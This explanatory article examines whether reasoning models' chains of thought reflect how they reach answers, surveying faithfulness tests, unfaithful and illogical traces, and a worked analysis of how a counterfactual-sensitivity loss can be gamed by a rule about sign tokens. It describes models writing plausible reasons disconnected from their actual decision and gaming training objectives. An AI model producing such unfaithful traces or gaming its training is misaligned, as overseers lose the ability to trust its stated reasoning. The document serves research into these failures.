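# Shortcut learning in reasoning models: how a model can ignore its reasoning trace by learning a rule about surface tokens

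## Reasoning traces, final answers and shortcuts

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. These steps form its trace, which most research papers call a chain of thought. Developers usually produce a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, or by training a model on steps that another model wrote. People read traces to find out how a model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that 21.7% make claims that hold only if the trace reflects the model's actual computation.

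Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace by editing the trace. They change an operator or cut a step, then check whether the answer changes. Some also train models on edited traces, hoping to make the answer depend more on the steps. But a model may learn a shortcut, a simple rule about the edited token that lets it do well on the edits without using the surrounding steps.

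### Two routes from question to answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol such as a minus sign. The model takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The trace comes out of this loop and so does the answer, which is simply what the model writes last. Leaving aside any instructions that accompany the question, *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives the process as a product:

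$$P(\text{trace}, \text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = P(\text{trace} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{trace})$$

The last factor contains both the trace and the question, because the question's tokens stay in the model's input. The model can therefore reach an answer through the trace or directly from the question. If it takes the direct route, it bypasses the trace, however sensible the trace looks.

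*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an algebra problem about an invented population in which 30% of people own at least one TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of the population that has at least four. The trace multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and the model picks option D. The printed text would be the same whether the model picked D because the trace had reached 7.2%, because the network had worked out the product internally, or because the problem was in its training data. In the last two cases, the model would have picked D whatever the trace contained.

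*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) distinguishes reasoning, where a model draws its answer from the trace, from explaining, where it writes a trace to fit an answer it already leans towards. Real models probably do some of each. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2024 work by Dutta and colleagues, who found both pathways running at once inside a model and converging in its later layers.

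Even a model that uses its trace can reason badly. *CausalFlip* (2026) points out that the model generates each step by next-token prediction from the question and the earlier steps, so a step can follow from a surface association as easily as from the structure of the problem.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures that follow this pattern, but its accuracy falls to chance when the experimenters move the shapes around, because it learned location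 instead of shape. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so nothing in those pictures indicates which rule the designers intended.

Language tasks have the same problem. In natural language inference, a model has to judge whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were relying on word overlap, answering yes if every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This rule correctly gives a yes when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge". But it also gives a yes when the second is "The actor was paid by the judge", which the first does not imply.

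In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. They then built a test set on which the rule fails half the time. Four models that had scored well on ordinary test data, including the then state-of-the-art BERT, mostly got less than 10% of the failing cases right, where chance is 50%. They attribute this to the rule being correct so often in training that a model has little loss to reduce by abandoning it. Even the 261 counterexamples gave less signal against the rule than one might expect, because in 133 of them the first sentence had a negation and the second did not. A model could fit those by learning an extra shortcut about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

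Words like "not" seem especially prone to becoming shortcuts. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined why BERT reached 77% on a task where it had to pick which of two sentences makes an argument work. In 64% of the items, only one of the two sentences contained "not", and picking that sentence was right 61% of the time. BERT reached 71% when it saw only the two sentences, without the argument. Niven and Kao then added a mirrored copy of every item, with the claim negated and the correct choice switched, so that the cue words appeared equally often in right and wrong choices. BERT's best run fell to 53%. A rule based on a plus or minus sign in a reasoning trace would be a similar shortcut.

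BERT also relied on "not" somewhat less than the simpler models did, because it had picked up subtler cues as well. A stronger learner may therefore find more shortcuts instead of avoiding them.

### What a reward for the final answer leaves open

In reinforcement learning for reasoning models, a program usually compares the final answer with a known correct one and gives, say, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program does not score the trace. In the TV problem, a trace that multiplies correctly and ends in option D scores 1, and so does a trace that makes a mistake, arrives at 6% and still ends in option D. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) state in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that current training of this kind does not encourage models to get intermediate steps right or to write down the reasoning they actually use.

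The reward still favors using the written steps on some problems. If the model can't solve a problem without them, attempts that use them will succeed more often, and training will strengthen whatever those attempts had in common. But this preference is indirect, and it fades on problems the model can solve with or without the steps. On those, both routes earn the reward, just as location and shape both fit the pictures of stars and moons.

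### The original edited-trace test

Lanham and colleagues tested how much an answer depends on its trace. Their main model was a 175-billion-parameter assistant that predated reasoning models, and its traces averaged only four sentences. They sampled 100 traces for each question on eight multiple-choice tasks, then altered the traces.

In one test, researchers cut the trace off after each sentence in turn, starting from an empty trace, and asked the model for its answer immediately. If the answer is already settled after one sentence, the rest of the trace probably didn't contribute to it. In another test, they used a language model to add a mistake to one sentence, then had the original model continue the trace from there. In the TV problem, the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the original model then calculated 6%, and its final answer changed from 7.2% to 4.67% (6% was not one of the options).

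Paraphrasing is the opposite test, since rewording the steps should not affect a model that uses their content. The researchers had a language model with no access to the question reword the opening of the trace, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the original wording did not contain hidden information. They also replaced the trace with rows of dots to test whether the extra computation alone improved accuracy, and found that it did not.

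For truncation and inserted mistakes, Lanham and colleagues summarised how often the answer changed in a score that is zero when it never does. Four of the eight tasks show the spread:

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
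| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On ARC Easy, writing a trace helped the model little, and the model mostly ignored it. On AQuA, the trace helped much more, and the model relied on it. The LogiQA answers depended quite heavily on the trace but were hardly any better for it, so a model can rely on a trace without benefiting much from it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the larger model could often predict the answer confidently without a trace.

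They could not independently observe the model's internal process, and they treated each test only as a way to rule out one kind of failure. Variants of the test are still in use. For instance, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes.

When Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning traces in 2023, the model had not been trained on edited traces, so a changed answer was decent evidence that the mistake had carried through the later steps. A changed answer is weaker evidence if the training loss rewards changed answers, because the model may have only learned a rule for changing its answer when a sign flips.

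### Unused, incomplete and illogical traces

Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a trace reflects the computation behind the answer. But each study measures it differently, and researchers call at least three different failures "unfaithfulness".

A model may not use its trace. Editing the trace can detect this failure, but an unchanged answer is weaker evidence than it seems. A model might start with a tentative answer, use the trace to check it and find that it holds. The answer would not change on that question, but the same check would catch an error on another. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason not to equate getting the same answer with and without a trace with unfaithfulness. The answers mostly matched on questions where the model's initial belief was strong, while unfaithfulness itself was more likely where that belief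 was weak.

A trace can also influence the answer yet omit something else that shaped it. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to one such question in 198 of 200 attempts, and no to its opposite in 126 of 200. Often the model cited different facts in the two traces, such as two release dates for the same film, so that each trace supported its own answer. The researchers have preliminary evidence that an unmentioned bias towards yes or no influenced which facts the model cited. If so, correcting the date might well change the answer, and the trace would then pass an edit test without revealing the bias. The rates varied widely, from 13.49% of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode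 on. Hints planted in the prompt can cause the same kind of omission.

In the remaining failure, the trace itself contains a step that does not follow. Arcuschin and colleagues call these steps "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", but here "shortcut" means a leap in an argument, not a learned rule as in Geirhos and colleagues' work. They looked for such leaps in six models' correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, noted that *n* = 1 works and tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*. The answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination.

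The answers that followed these illogical jumps probably came at least partly from somewhere other than the written argument, though Arcuschin and colleagues did not look inside the models to see where. Bad logic alone doesn't show this, because a model can itself reason badly, and Barez and colleagues therefore don't strictly require a faithful trace to be sound. But when Arcuschin and colleagues showed the strongest models the same steps separately, the models classified them as clearly illogical. The jumps also recurred too often to be random slips. On questions with a confirmed jump, 65% of fresh attempts contained one again, against a baseline of 18.8%. For all three developers, reasoning models made fewer such jumps than ordinary models. Models made them with and without reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so outcome-only reward can't be the whole cause.

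### Measuring how far an edit moves the answer

Counting changed answers misses shifts in probability that are too small to change the answer. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, a kinetic-energy problem that also mentioned the laboratory's irrelevant floor area. The model correctly answered 36.0 joules for all four floor areas. But from the smallest area to the largest, the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats (natural-log units), so its probability shrank by a factor of about 2.8.

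That figure follows a single answer. To compare the probabilities of all the possible answers before and after an edit, researchers often use the KL divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outcomes it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to the answer "7" and 0.1 to everything else when the trace is intact, and 0.6 and 0.4 after an edit. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats. If the edit had changed nothing, both ratios would be 1 and the divergence would be 0, its minimum. If the edit had reversed the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be about 1.76 nats.

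The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping *P* and *Q* in the first example changes the divergence from 0.226 to 0.311. The divergence also has no upper limit. If the edit lowers the probability of "7" to 0.001, the divergence is about 5.9, and it keeps growing as that probability approaches zero.

The formula doesn't measure whether the new answer is right. If the edited steps now lead to 3, one model might shift probability from 7 to 3, while another might scatter the same amount over random numbers. Both get 0.226, because the outcomes are grouped only as "7" and "everything else".

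## What an edit to the trace rewards: the sign-token rule worked through

Training on edited traces may not teach a model to follow its reasoning steps if another rule would lower the training loss just as well.

In *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) introduced Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR), a fine-tuning method that changes operators in the model's own traces and rewards the model when its answer changes too. They warn that a model can game simple edits, such as always swapping plus for minus, by learning a surface rule like "if you see '+', ignore it". Taken literally, that rule gets no reward under their loss, but a similar rule that treats one sign as the mark of an edit can get as much reward as doing the arithmetic.

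### The CSR loss

In each training step, the model reads a question $X$ and writes a trace $T$ and an answer $Y$. An editor then changes one or more operators in the trace to produce $T'$. A checking program, the verifier, confirms that the original trace is valid and the edited one is not. Finally, the model reads the same question with $T'$ in place of $T$, which gives a second probability distribution over answers. The loss is

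$$L = -\ln P(Y_{\text{true}} \mid T, X) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid T, X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid T', X)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary task loss, which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The second contains the KL divergence between the answers on the clean and edited traces. Training minimizes $L$ and the divergence is subtracted, so a larger divergence lowers the loss. This makes CSR a sensitivity objective, a loss that rewards the model when its answer changes after an edit breaks the trace. The constant λ weights the divergence relative to the task loss. Akter and colleagues use 0.5, so two nats of divergence offset one nat of task loss. If the verifier rejects a pair of traces, only the task loss applies to that example.

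The loss only requires the model's answer on the edited trace to be far from its answer on the original trace, without specifying what the new answer should be.

### One edited line and six ways to answer

Akter and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. How much does she have left? The trace first gives her spending as 4 * 2 = 8 dollars and ends with "20 - 8 = 12". The edit changes the last line to "20 + 8 = 12", leaving the 12 in place. A model with standard fine-tuning answers 12 with either trace. The CSR-trained model answers 12 with the clean trace and 28 with the edited one.

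A model could follow any of several rules here:

| Rule | Answer after "20 - 8 = 12" | Answer after "20 + 8 = 12" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the question and skip the trace | 12 | 12 |
| Copy the result stated in the last line | 12 | 12 |
| Read the line but ignore the sign | 12 | 12 |
| Notice the slip and restore the minus sign | 12 | 12 |
| Recompute the line as written | 12 | 28 |
| Treat the plus sign as the mark of an edit | 12 | anything but 12 |

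The two traces differ only in the sign token. If a model's output doesn't depend on that token, its two answer distributions are identical and the divergence between them is zero. A model that ignores the sign therefore gets no reward, the same as a model that ignores the whole trace.

Suppose the model gives 12 a probability of 0.95 on the clean trace. Its task loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If the probability of 12 drops to 0.05 on the edited trace, the divergence, with all other answers lumped together, is

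$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.65 \text{ nats}$$

At λ = 0.5, this lowers the total loss by 1.33, to about −1.27. For a model that answers 12 both times, the loss stays at 0.05.

Where the lost probability goes barely affects the divergence. Suppose ten other possible answers each have probability 0.005 on the clean trace. The full divergence is about 2.77 if the model moves the lost probability to 28, and the same if it moves it to 5, a number unrelated to the problem. Spreading the probability evenly over all ten gives 2.65. The loss therefore rewards a confident new answer slightly more than a scattered one, but it gives no extra reward for the answer that follows from the edited line.

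The CSR-trained model answered 28, which Akter and colleagues describe as "proving genuine trace dependence". The answer is decent evidence that the model used the numbers and the sign in the last line on this problem, since a model that had only learned to avoid 12 would have no particular reason to answer 28. But this is one example, and the loss would have been just as low if the model had answered 5.

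Recomputing can even earn less reward than reacting to the sign. If the editor had changed the earlier step to "4 / 2 = 8" and left the last line alone, a model that recomputes only the last line would still get 20 − 8 = 12 and earn nothing. A model that carries the new result of the division forward would get 20 − 2 = 18 and earn the reward, as would one that abandons its answer whenever it finds an out-of-place sign. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that a single swap may fail to invalidate a long chain of steps, especially if it comes early. They treat such swaps as a weak training signal, but these swaps can also reward a simple rule over a reasonable way of reading the trace.

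They also tried other versions of the second term. One pushed the answers on the edited trace towards a uniform distribution, in which every answer is equally likely. Under that objective, confidently answering 28 is about as bad as confidently answering 12, and the best policy is to guess at random when there is a broken step. They found that this version made models sensitive to edits but hurt accuracy more than the KL version, which they kept.

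The KL version also rewards overshooting, because the divergence has no upper limit. Akter and colleagues smooth probabilities close to zero, which should cap the reward. Below the cap, the reward still rises as the model becomes more certain that the answer is not 12.

### When a rule about the sign pays

The warning about gaming makes sense if the swap runs in only one direction. Suppose all the training problems are additions and the editor always turns plus into minus, so "20 + 8 = 28" becomes "20 - 8 = 28". Every edited trace then contains a minus sign, and no clean trace does. On clean traces, a model can ignore the plus sign and either answer from the question or copy the stated result. It can then move away from that answer whenever the trace contains a minus sign. This earns the full 2.65 nats without any arithmetic on the trace.

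"If you see '+', ignore it" is half of this rule, and the model earns the reward through the other half, its reaction to the minus sign. The Jessie edit goes the opposite way, changing a minus sign to a plus sign. If the editor only made changes in that direction, the plus sign would mark the edit, and ignoring it would be a mistake.

The rule gets expensive when some of the clean problems are subtractions. Their clean traces contain a minus sign, so the model abandons a correct answer. Its task loss on each of them is −ln 0.05, about 3.00, instead of 0.05. These problems also bring in no divergence reward, since they have no plus sign to swap (assuming one operator per trace). Compared with ignoring the sign everywhere, the rule gains 1.33 on each addition and loses 2.94 on each subtraction. If $s$ is the share of subtractions, the rule comes out ahead when

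$$1.33\,(1 - s) > 2.94\,s$$

which means when fewer than about 31% of the problems are subtractions.

Recomputing is better than the sign rule if any of the problems are clean subtractions, because it earns the reward on additions and also gets the subtractions right. But the advantage may be small: if 5% of the problems are subtractions, it is only about 0.15 nats per problem on average. The word-overlap rule in natural language inference persisted through training for a similar reason.

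If the editor swaps signs in both directions and half the problems are subtractions, a minus sign is as common in clean traces as in edited ones, so the sign alone no longer indicates whether a trace is clean. A model that still abandons its answer at every minus sign gets half of the clean problems wrong but keeps the whole divergence reward. On a subtraction, it rejects 12 on the clean trace and accepts it on the edited one, the reverse of what it should do, but the two distributions are just as far apart. Its average task loss is 1.52, and subtracting the reward of 1.33 leaves 0.20. That is worse than ignoring the sign (0.05) and much worse than recomputing (−1.27), but only because of the task loss. With λ above about 0.56, the model would still beat one that ignores the sign.

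So a two-way swap makes the sign-only rule a bad one, provided λ isn't too large. But a model can still do well without recomputing if it combines the sign with a second cue. One such cue is the question, which asks how much money Jessie has left. That calls for subtraction, so a plus sign in the last line looks out of place. Another cue is the size of the result. A model can tell that "20 + 8 = 12" is wrong by comparing 12 with 20, without doing the addition, because adding 8 can't produce a smaller number. Likewise, "20 - 8 = 28" is wrong because subtracting 8 can't produce a larger number.

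A model that reacts to these mismatches answers correctly on every clean trace and changes its answer on every edited one, so its loss is as low as that of a model that recomputes the answer. It reads part of the trace, so it doesn't ignore the trace completely, but it uses what it reads only to detect edits and can get its answer from somewhere else.

Edits can be random in several ways, and some help more than others. In a simpler version of the method, Akter and colleagues randomly chose which operator to swap, to stop the model from learning to attend only to the last equation. This prevents a rule based on position, but the model can still learn to look for mismatched signs wherever they occur.

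Elsewhere, the paper describes a worry that the model might learn to "always change the answer if any operator changes", which fits the paper's loss much better than the worry about ignoring plus signs. It gives two reasons to doubt this. The trained models mostly keep their answers when someone paraphrases the text, and they react more strongly to swaps between multiplication and division than to swaps between plus and minus.

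A skeptic would not find either reason decisive. A paraphrase leaves the operators unchanged, so a model with a rule about operators would also keep its answer. And a mismatch detector could easily be more sensitive to some operators than to others. For example, "4 / 2 = 8" is off by a factor of four, which may be easier to detect than a sum that is off by 16.

### Rewarding the right answer on a broken trace

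An invariance objective has the opposite aim. It rewards the model for giving the correct answer even when the trace is broken, usually to make the model robust to errors. In the Jessie problem the loss on the edited trace would be

$$L_{\text{inv}} = -\ln P(12 \mid T', X)$$

A model that ignores the sign still gives 12 a probability of 0.95, so its loss is about 0.05. A model that recomputes the line shifts its probability to 28 and leaves only 0.05 on 12, so its loss is about 3.00. An invariance objective therefore strongly rewards the rule "If you see '+', ignore it."

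| Policy on the edited trace | Divergence reward (nats, higher is better) | Invariance loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sign | 0 | 0.05 |
| Ignore the whole trace | 0 | 0.05 |
| Restore the minus sign | 0 | 0.05 |
| Recompute the line | about 2.65 | 3.00 |
| Drop the answer on seeing the sign | about 2.65 | 3.00 |

A person would probably want a robust model to restore the minus sign, but doing so scores no better than ignoring the trace. The model can safely keep reading the rest of the trace if the edits only affect signs, but if they can affect any part of it, the safest policy is to answer from the question alone.

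In an online discussion of an experiment on simulated loan approvals, a commenter extended this argument by proposing to run two episodes whose prompts differ in one decisive keyword, swap their traces partway through, and continue training. The trace would then often point to the wrong decision while the prompt still pointed to the right one. The commenter predicted that the model would end up relying entirely on the keyword while still writing plausible reasons for its decisions. The loss figures above are consistent with this prediction.

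Sensitivity and invariance objectives fail in different ways, so the meaning of a model's response to an edited trace depends on which one it was trained on. A model trained for invariance may keep its answer because it repaired the error or because it stopped using the trace. If a model trained for sensitivity changes its answer, it may have followed the edited steps or only detected the edit.

### A learned editor

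Akter and colleagues propose to prevent gaming by training a second network to choose the edits. This editor is a small transformer with six layers. It reads the question and the trace, proposes changes to the operators, and learns by reinforcement from the reward

$$R = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid T, X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid T', X)\big) - c \times \text{length of the edit}$$

where $c$ is a constant that keeps the edits short. The editor is also supposed to turn valid traces into invalid ones. The sample code for its reward contains only the two terms above, though, so the validity requirement seems to take effect mainly through the verifier, which decides which edits count towards the model's loss.

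The model and the network that searches for edits are both trained to increase the divergence, which raises the editor's reward and lowers the model's loss. The editor gets no reward for edits that break the trace but leave the model's answer at 12. An adversarial editor would look for those edits, because they expose steps that the model doesn't use.

Suppose the model already reacts to a wrong sign in the last line but ignores the first line. The editor's reward is 2.65 nats for an edit to the last line and zero for an edit to the first. The editor will learn to change the last line, so the model gets more training on the reaction it already has and less on reacting to the first line. The two networks can settle on a convention in which the editor makes a certain kind of change and the model responds to it.

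Akter and colleagues report that 72% of the learned editor's changes target operators in the final step, compared with 30% for random edits. They take this as a sign that the editor finds the operators with the most influence on the answer. This may well be right, because the last step usually matters most, but a convention between the two networks would produce the same pattern. The reward has no term for variety, so it doesn't encourage an editor that has found one reliable kind of edit to try others.

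The validity check is still useful. Without it, the model could learn to change its answer whenever the editor inserted a stray word or replaced one synonym with another. The verifier finds such reworded traces valid and excludes those pairs from the divergence term, so the model gains nothing by reacting to them. For ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, the verifier is a small inference engine that checks whether the proof still entails its conclusion. For programming problems, an edit counts only if it makes at least one unit test fail. These demanding checks tie the model's reward to real damage in the trace, to the extent that the verifier is accurate.

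A model can respond to a damaged trace in different ways and still earn the reward. In every pair that counts, the original trace is valid and the edited one is invalid, so a model could earn the full reward by learning to check validity as the verifier does and dropping its answer whenever the check fails. For arithmetic, this would take some skill and would be a much better outcome than reacting to plus signs, but it still would not mean that the answer comes from the steps.

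The edit in the Jessie example is also useful because it leaves the old result, 12, in place, so a model that copies the last number earns no reward. If the editor had also updated the result, giving "20 + 8 = 28", that model would answer 28 and earn the full reward.

### The shortcut-prevention theorem

Akter and colleagues also offer a theorem that CSR prevents shortcuts. It concerns a model $f$ that can use either a shortcut feature $S$, such as matching keywords, or a valid trace $T$. They assume that the edits cover more than half of the reasoning operators, that λ exceeds some minimum, and that $S$ is not causally connected to the valid edits. Training then converges to a model for which

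$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial T} \gg \frac{\partial f}{\partial S}$$

In other words, its output responds much more to the trace than to the shortcut.

The proof assumes that an edit doesn't change the shortcut, so the model's dependence on $S$ is the same on the clean and edited traces. According to the proof, the divergence term therefore provides no gradient for the shortcut, and only the task loss updates it. Edits that change the answer do provide a gradient for the trace, with a positive lower bound on its size. If λ is large enough, this gradient dominates, and the model comes to rely on the trace.

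The condition about causal connection is reasonable for shortcuts that rely on the question's wording. For example, a model might have learned that "left" in a word problem means subtraction. Swapping a sign in the trace doesn't change the question, so this shortcut satisfies the condition.

The theorem doesn't apply to the rule that motivated the learned editor, because that rule is keyed to the edit itself. Suppose the shortcut feature is a plus sign where a minus belongs. The edit creates that feature, so it is present in the edited trace but absent from the clean one. The first step of the proof therefore fails, and the divergence term rewards the model for using the feature.

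Even if the theorem applied, its conclusion wouldn't exclude the sign-token rule. The sign is a token in the trace, so a model that reacts only to signs is highly sensitive to $T$. The inequality compares the whole trace with something outside it, so it can hold for a model that uses one token of the trace and ignores the rest.

The proof for shortcuts in the question also has a gap, because equal dependence on $S$ in both distributions does not make the gradient of the divergence zero. In the earlier example, the probability of 12 was 0.95 on the clean trace and 0.05 on the edited one. If a shortcut raises both by 0.01, the divergence falls from 2.65 to about 2.54. The CSR term therefore penalizes a shortcut that pushes towards 12 on both traces, at least in this case. This penalty is a better reason than the proof's to expect CSR to weaken question-based shortcuts.

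A more awkward problem is that the argument about the trace assumes edits already change the answer. If a model ignores the trace completely, the answer distributions with and without the edit are equal, so the divergence between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Close to that point, the gradient is tiny. If the edit lowers the probability of 12 from 0.95 to 0.94, the divergence is less than 0.001 nats. Increasing λ scales up a small gradient but has no effect when the gradient is zero.

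In practice, few models ignore their traces so completely. Training will amplify whatever small reaction to the edit a model starts with, whether that reaction reflects recomputing or is mostly a response to an unexpected sign. Akter and colleagues describe their theory as "guiding principles rather than formal guarantees in practice", but it offers neither for a rule about the edit.

### What edits to one feature fail to teach

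Researchers met a version of this problem in counterfactually augmented data before they studied it in reasoning traces. Such data combines ordinary training examples with minimally edited copies that have a different correct label. The edits are meant to teach a model which words determine the label. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) studied why the results had been so mixed.

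In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" produces a contradiction. Every other word appears once with each label, so a word-counting classifier trained on this pair would give all the weight to the verb and none to "two". It would then miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something".

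Joshi and He made this precise with a linear model. Each example has robust features, whose relation to the label stays the same at test time, and spurious features, whose relation to the label can change. If the edits shift all the robust features to match the new label, the trained model gives the spurious features zero weight, as intended. If the edits shift only some of the robust features, the unedited ones look like spurious features, because they also stay the same when the label flips.

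They then derived a condition under which such incomplete edits do more harm than good. Write $\mu_r$ for the average position of the robust features in one class and $\mu_{r1}$ for the part that belongs to the edited ones. With $\|\mu_r\| = 1$, spurious features of the same strength and all variances equal to 1, training with the edits gives a larger test error than training without them if

$$\|\mu_{r1}\|^2 < \frac{1 + \sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

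So in this toy setting, editing features helps only if those features carry at least about three quarters of the robust signal.

The experiments showed a similar but less uniform effect in real language models. Joshi and He fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on natural language inference with 700 original examples and 700 edited copies. When all the edits inserted words or short phrases, the model got 79.3% right on new insertion edits, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. On edits that added or removed a negation, it got 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for ordinary training. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases transferred better to other kinds of edits, probably because this category is broad enough to include several of the others. Using more kinds of edits, with the total number of examples fixed, improved performance on a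 different dataset.

They also point out that if people turned every entailment into a non-entailment by inserting "not", the model would rely on negation alone. The real data was less extreme, but statements with a negation word were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited data than in the original data. On a test where negation words appear in statements that are not contradictions, accuracy was 49.6% after training on the edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

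Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had reached a similar practical conclusion in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Adding edited examples helped a model generalize, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples, and it sometimes made the model less robust to difficult cases. They still saw value in edited examples for testing.

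Operator swaps in a trace are incomplete edits in the same sense. The 20, the 8 and the order of the steps are identical in the clean and edited versions of Jessie's problem, so only the sign, alone or combined with something else, can account for the difference that the loss rewards. The analogy is imperfect because CSR also keeps the task loss on clean traces, which might reward a model for using the numbers. But the model can often get the numbers from the question instead of the trace. A model trained on operator swaps may therefore have learned little about what to do when "20 - 8" becomes "20 - 9".

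Joshi and He contrast edits that flip the label, which counter a model's tendency to react too little, with edits that preserve it, such as paraphrases, which counter its tendency to react too much. Sensitivity and invariance objectives could complement each other in the same way if the sensitivity objective used only broken traces and the invariance objective used only harmless rewordings. Together they would penalize a model that changes its answer at every edit, but not one that changes its answer at every wrong sign.

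Counterfactually augmented data has one advantage over the CSR loss, because each edited example comes with a new correct label. A trainer could do the same with Jessie's trace by making 28 the target and using the loss −ln P(28 | T′, X), which would give the three policies different scores. With the ten alternative answers from before, the loss would be about 0.10 for a model that recomputes, 2.35 for one that scatters its probability when the plus sign appears, and 5.30 for one that ignores the sign.

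Even then, a model could work out the 20 and the 8 from the question and take only the sign from the trace. To rule that out, the trainer would have to edit the numbers as well and compute a new target for each change.

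## Controlled training on synthetic arithmetic and corrupted traces

A loss calculation can show that two rules earn the same reward, but not which one a network will learn. This is hard to find out for a large pretrained model because outsiders rarely know what was in its training data. Some researchers have therefore trained small models from scratch on data they generated, or fine-tuned larger models on traces they deliberately corrupted. They know which rules fit their data, so they can often infer from a model's errors which rule it learned.

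### Chaining numbers and losing a sign

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on arithmetic problems with one to five steps. Each problem was a list of equations. The first combined two numbers, and each later one combined a new number with the variable from the previous step. The model had to answer without writing any steps. All the arithmetic was modulo 23, so results wrapped around to 0 after 22.

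When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model solved every test problem of the lengths it had trained on. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, which were longer than any in its training data. Lin and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on a slightly different problem into the original run and measures how much the output changes. The small network seemed to calculate each intermediate result without writing it down and use it in the next step. When the researchers limited its attention to the six tokens of the current step, it could no longer solve the problems, but it recovered when it could also see the previous step.

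They then shuffled the equations in the training data, and accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. Most of the errors came on problems that subtract a variable from a number, as the second line does here:

$$m = 16 - 5, \qquad z = 11 - m, \qquad b = z + 22$$

The correct values are *m* = 11, *z* = 0 and *b* = 22. The shortcut chains the numbers together, each with the sign it seems to have on the page, which gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44 (or 21 modulo 23). The correct chain is 11 − (16 − 5) + 22, so the shortcut gets the signs of 16 and 5 wrong. If the second equation were *z* = *m* − 11, the shortcut would give 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is right. The shortcut works as long as the problem never subtracts a variable.

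In the training data, a quarter of the steps after the first subtract a variable. A five-step problem has four such steps, so 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of these problems never subtract a variable. On the rest, chaining gives the right answer only by coincidence, roughly one time in 23. A model that only chained numbers would get about 35% of five-step problems right. The actual model got 37% to 43%, depending on the order of the equations.

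Its accuracy with the equations in forward order depended heavily on how many variables the problem subtracted:

| Steps in the problem | No subtracted variable | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

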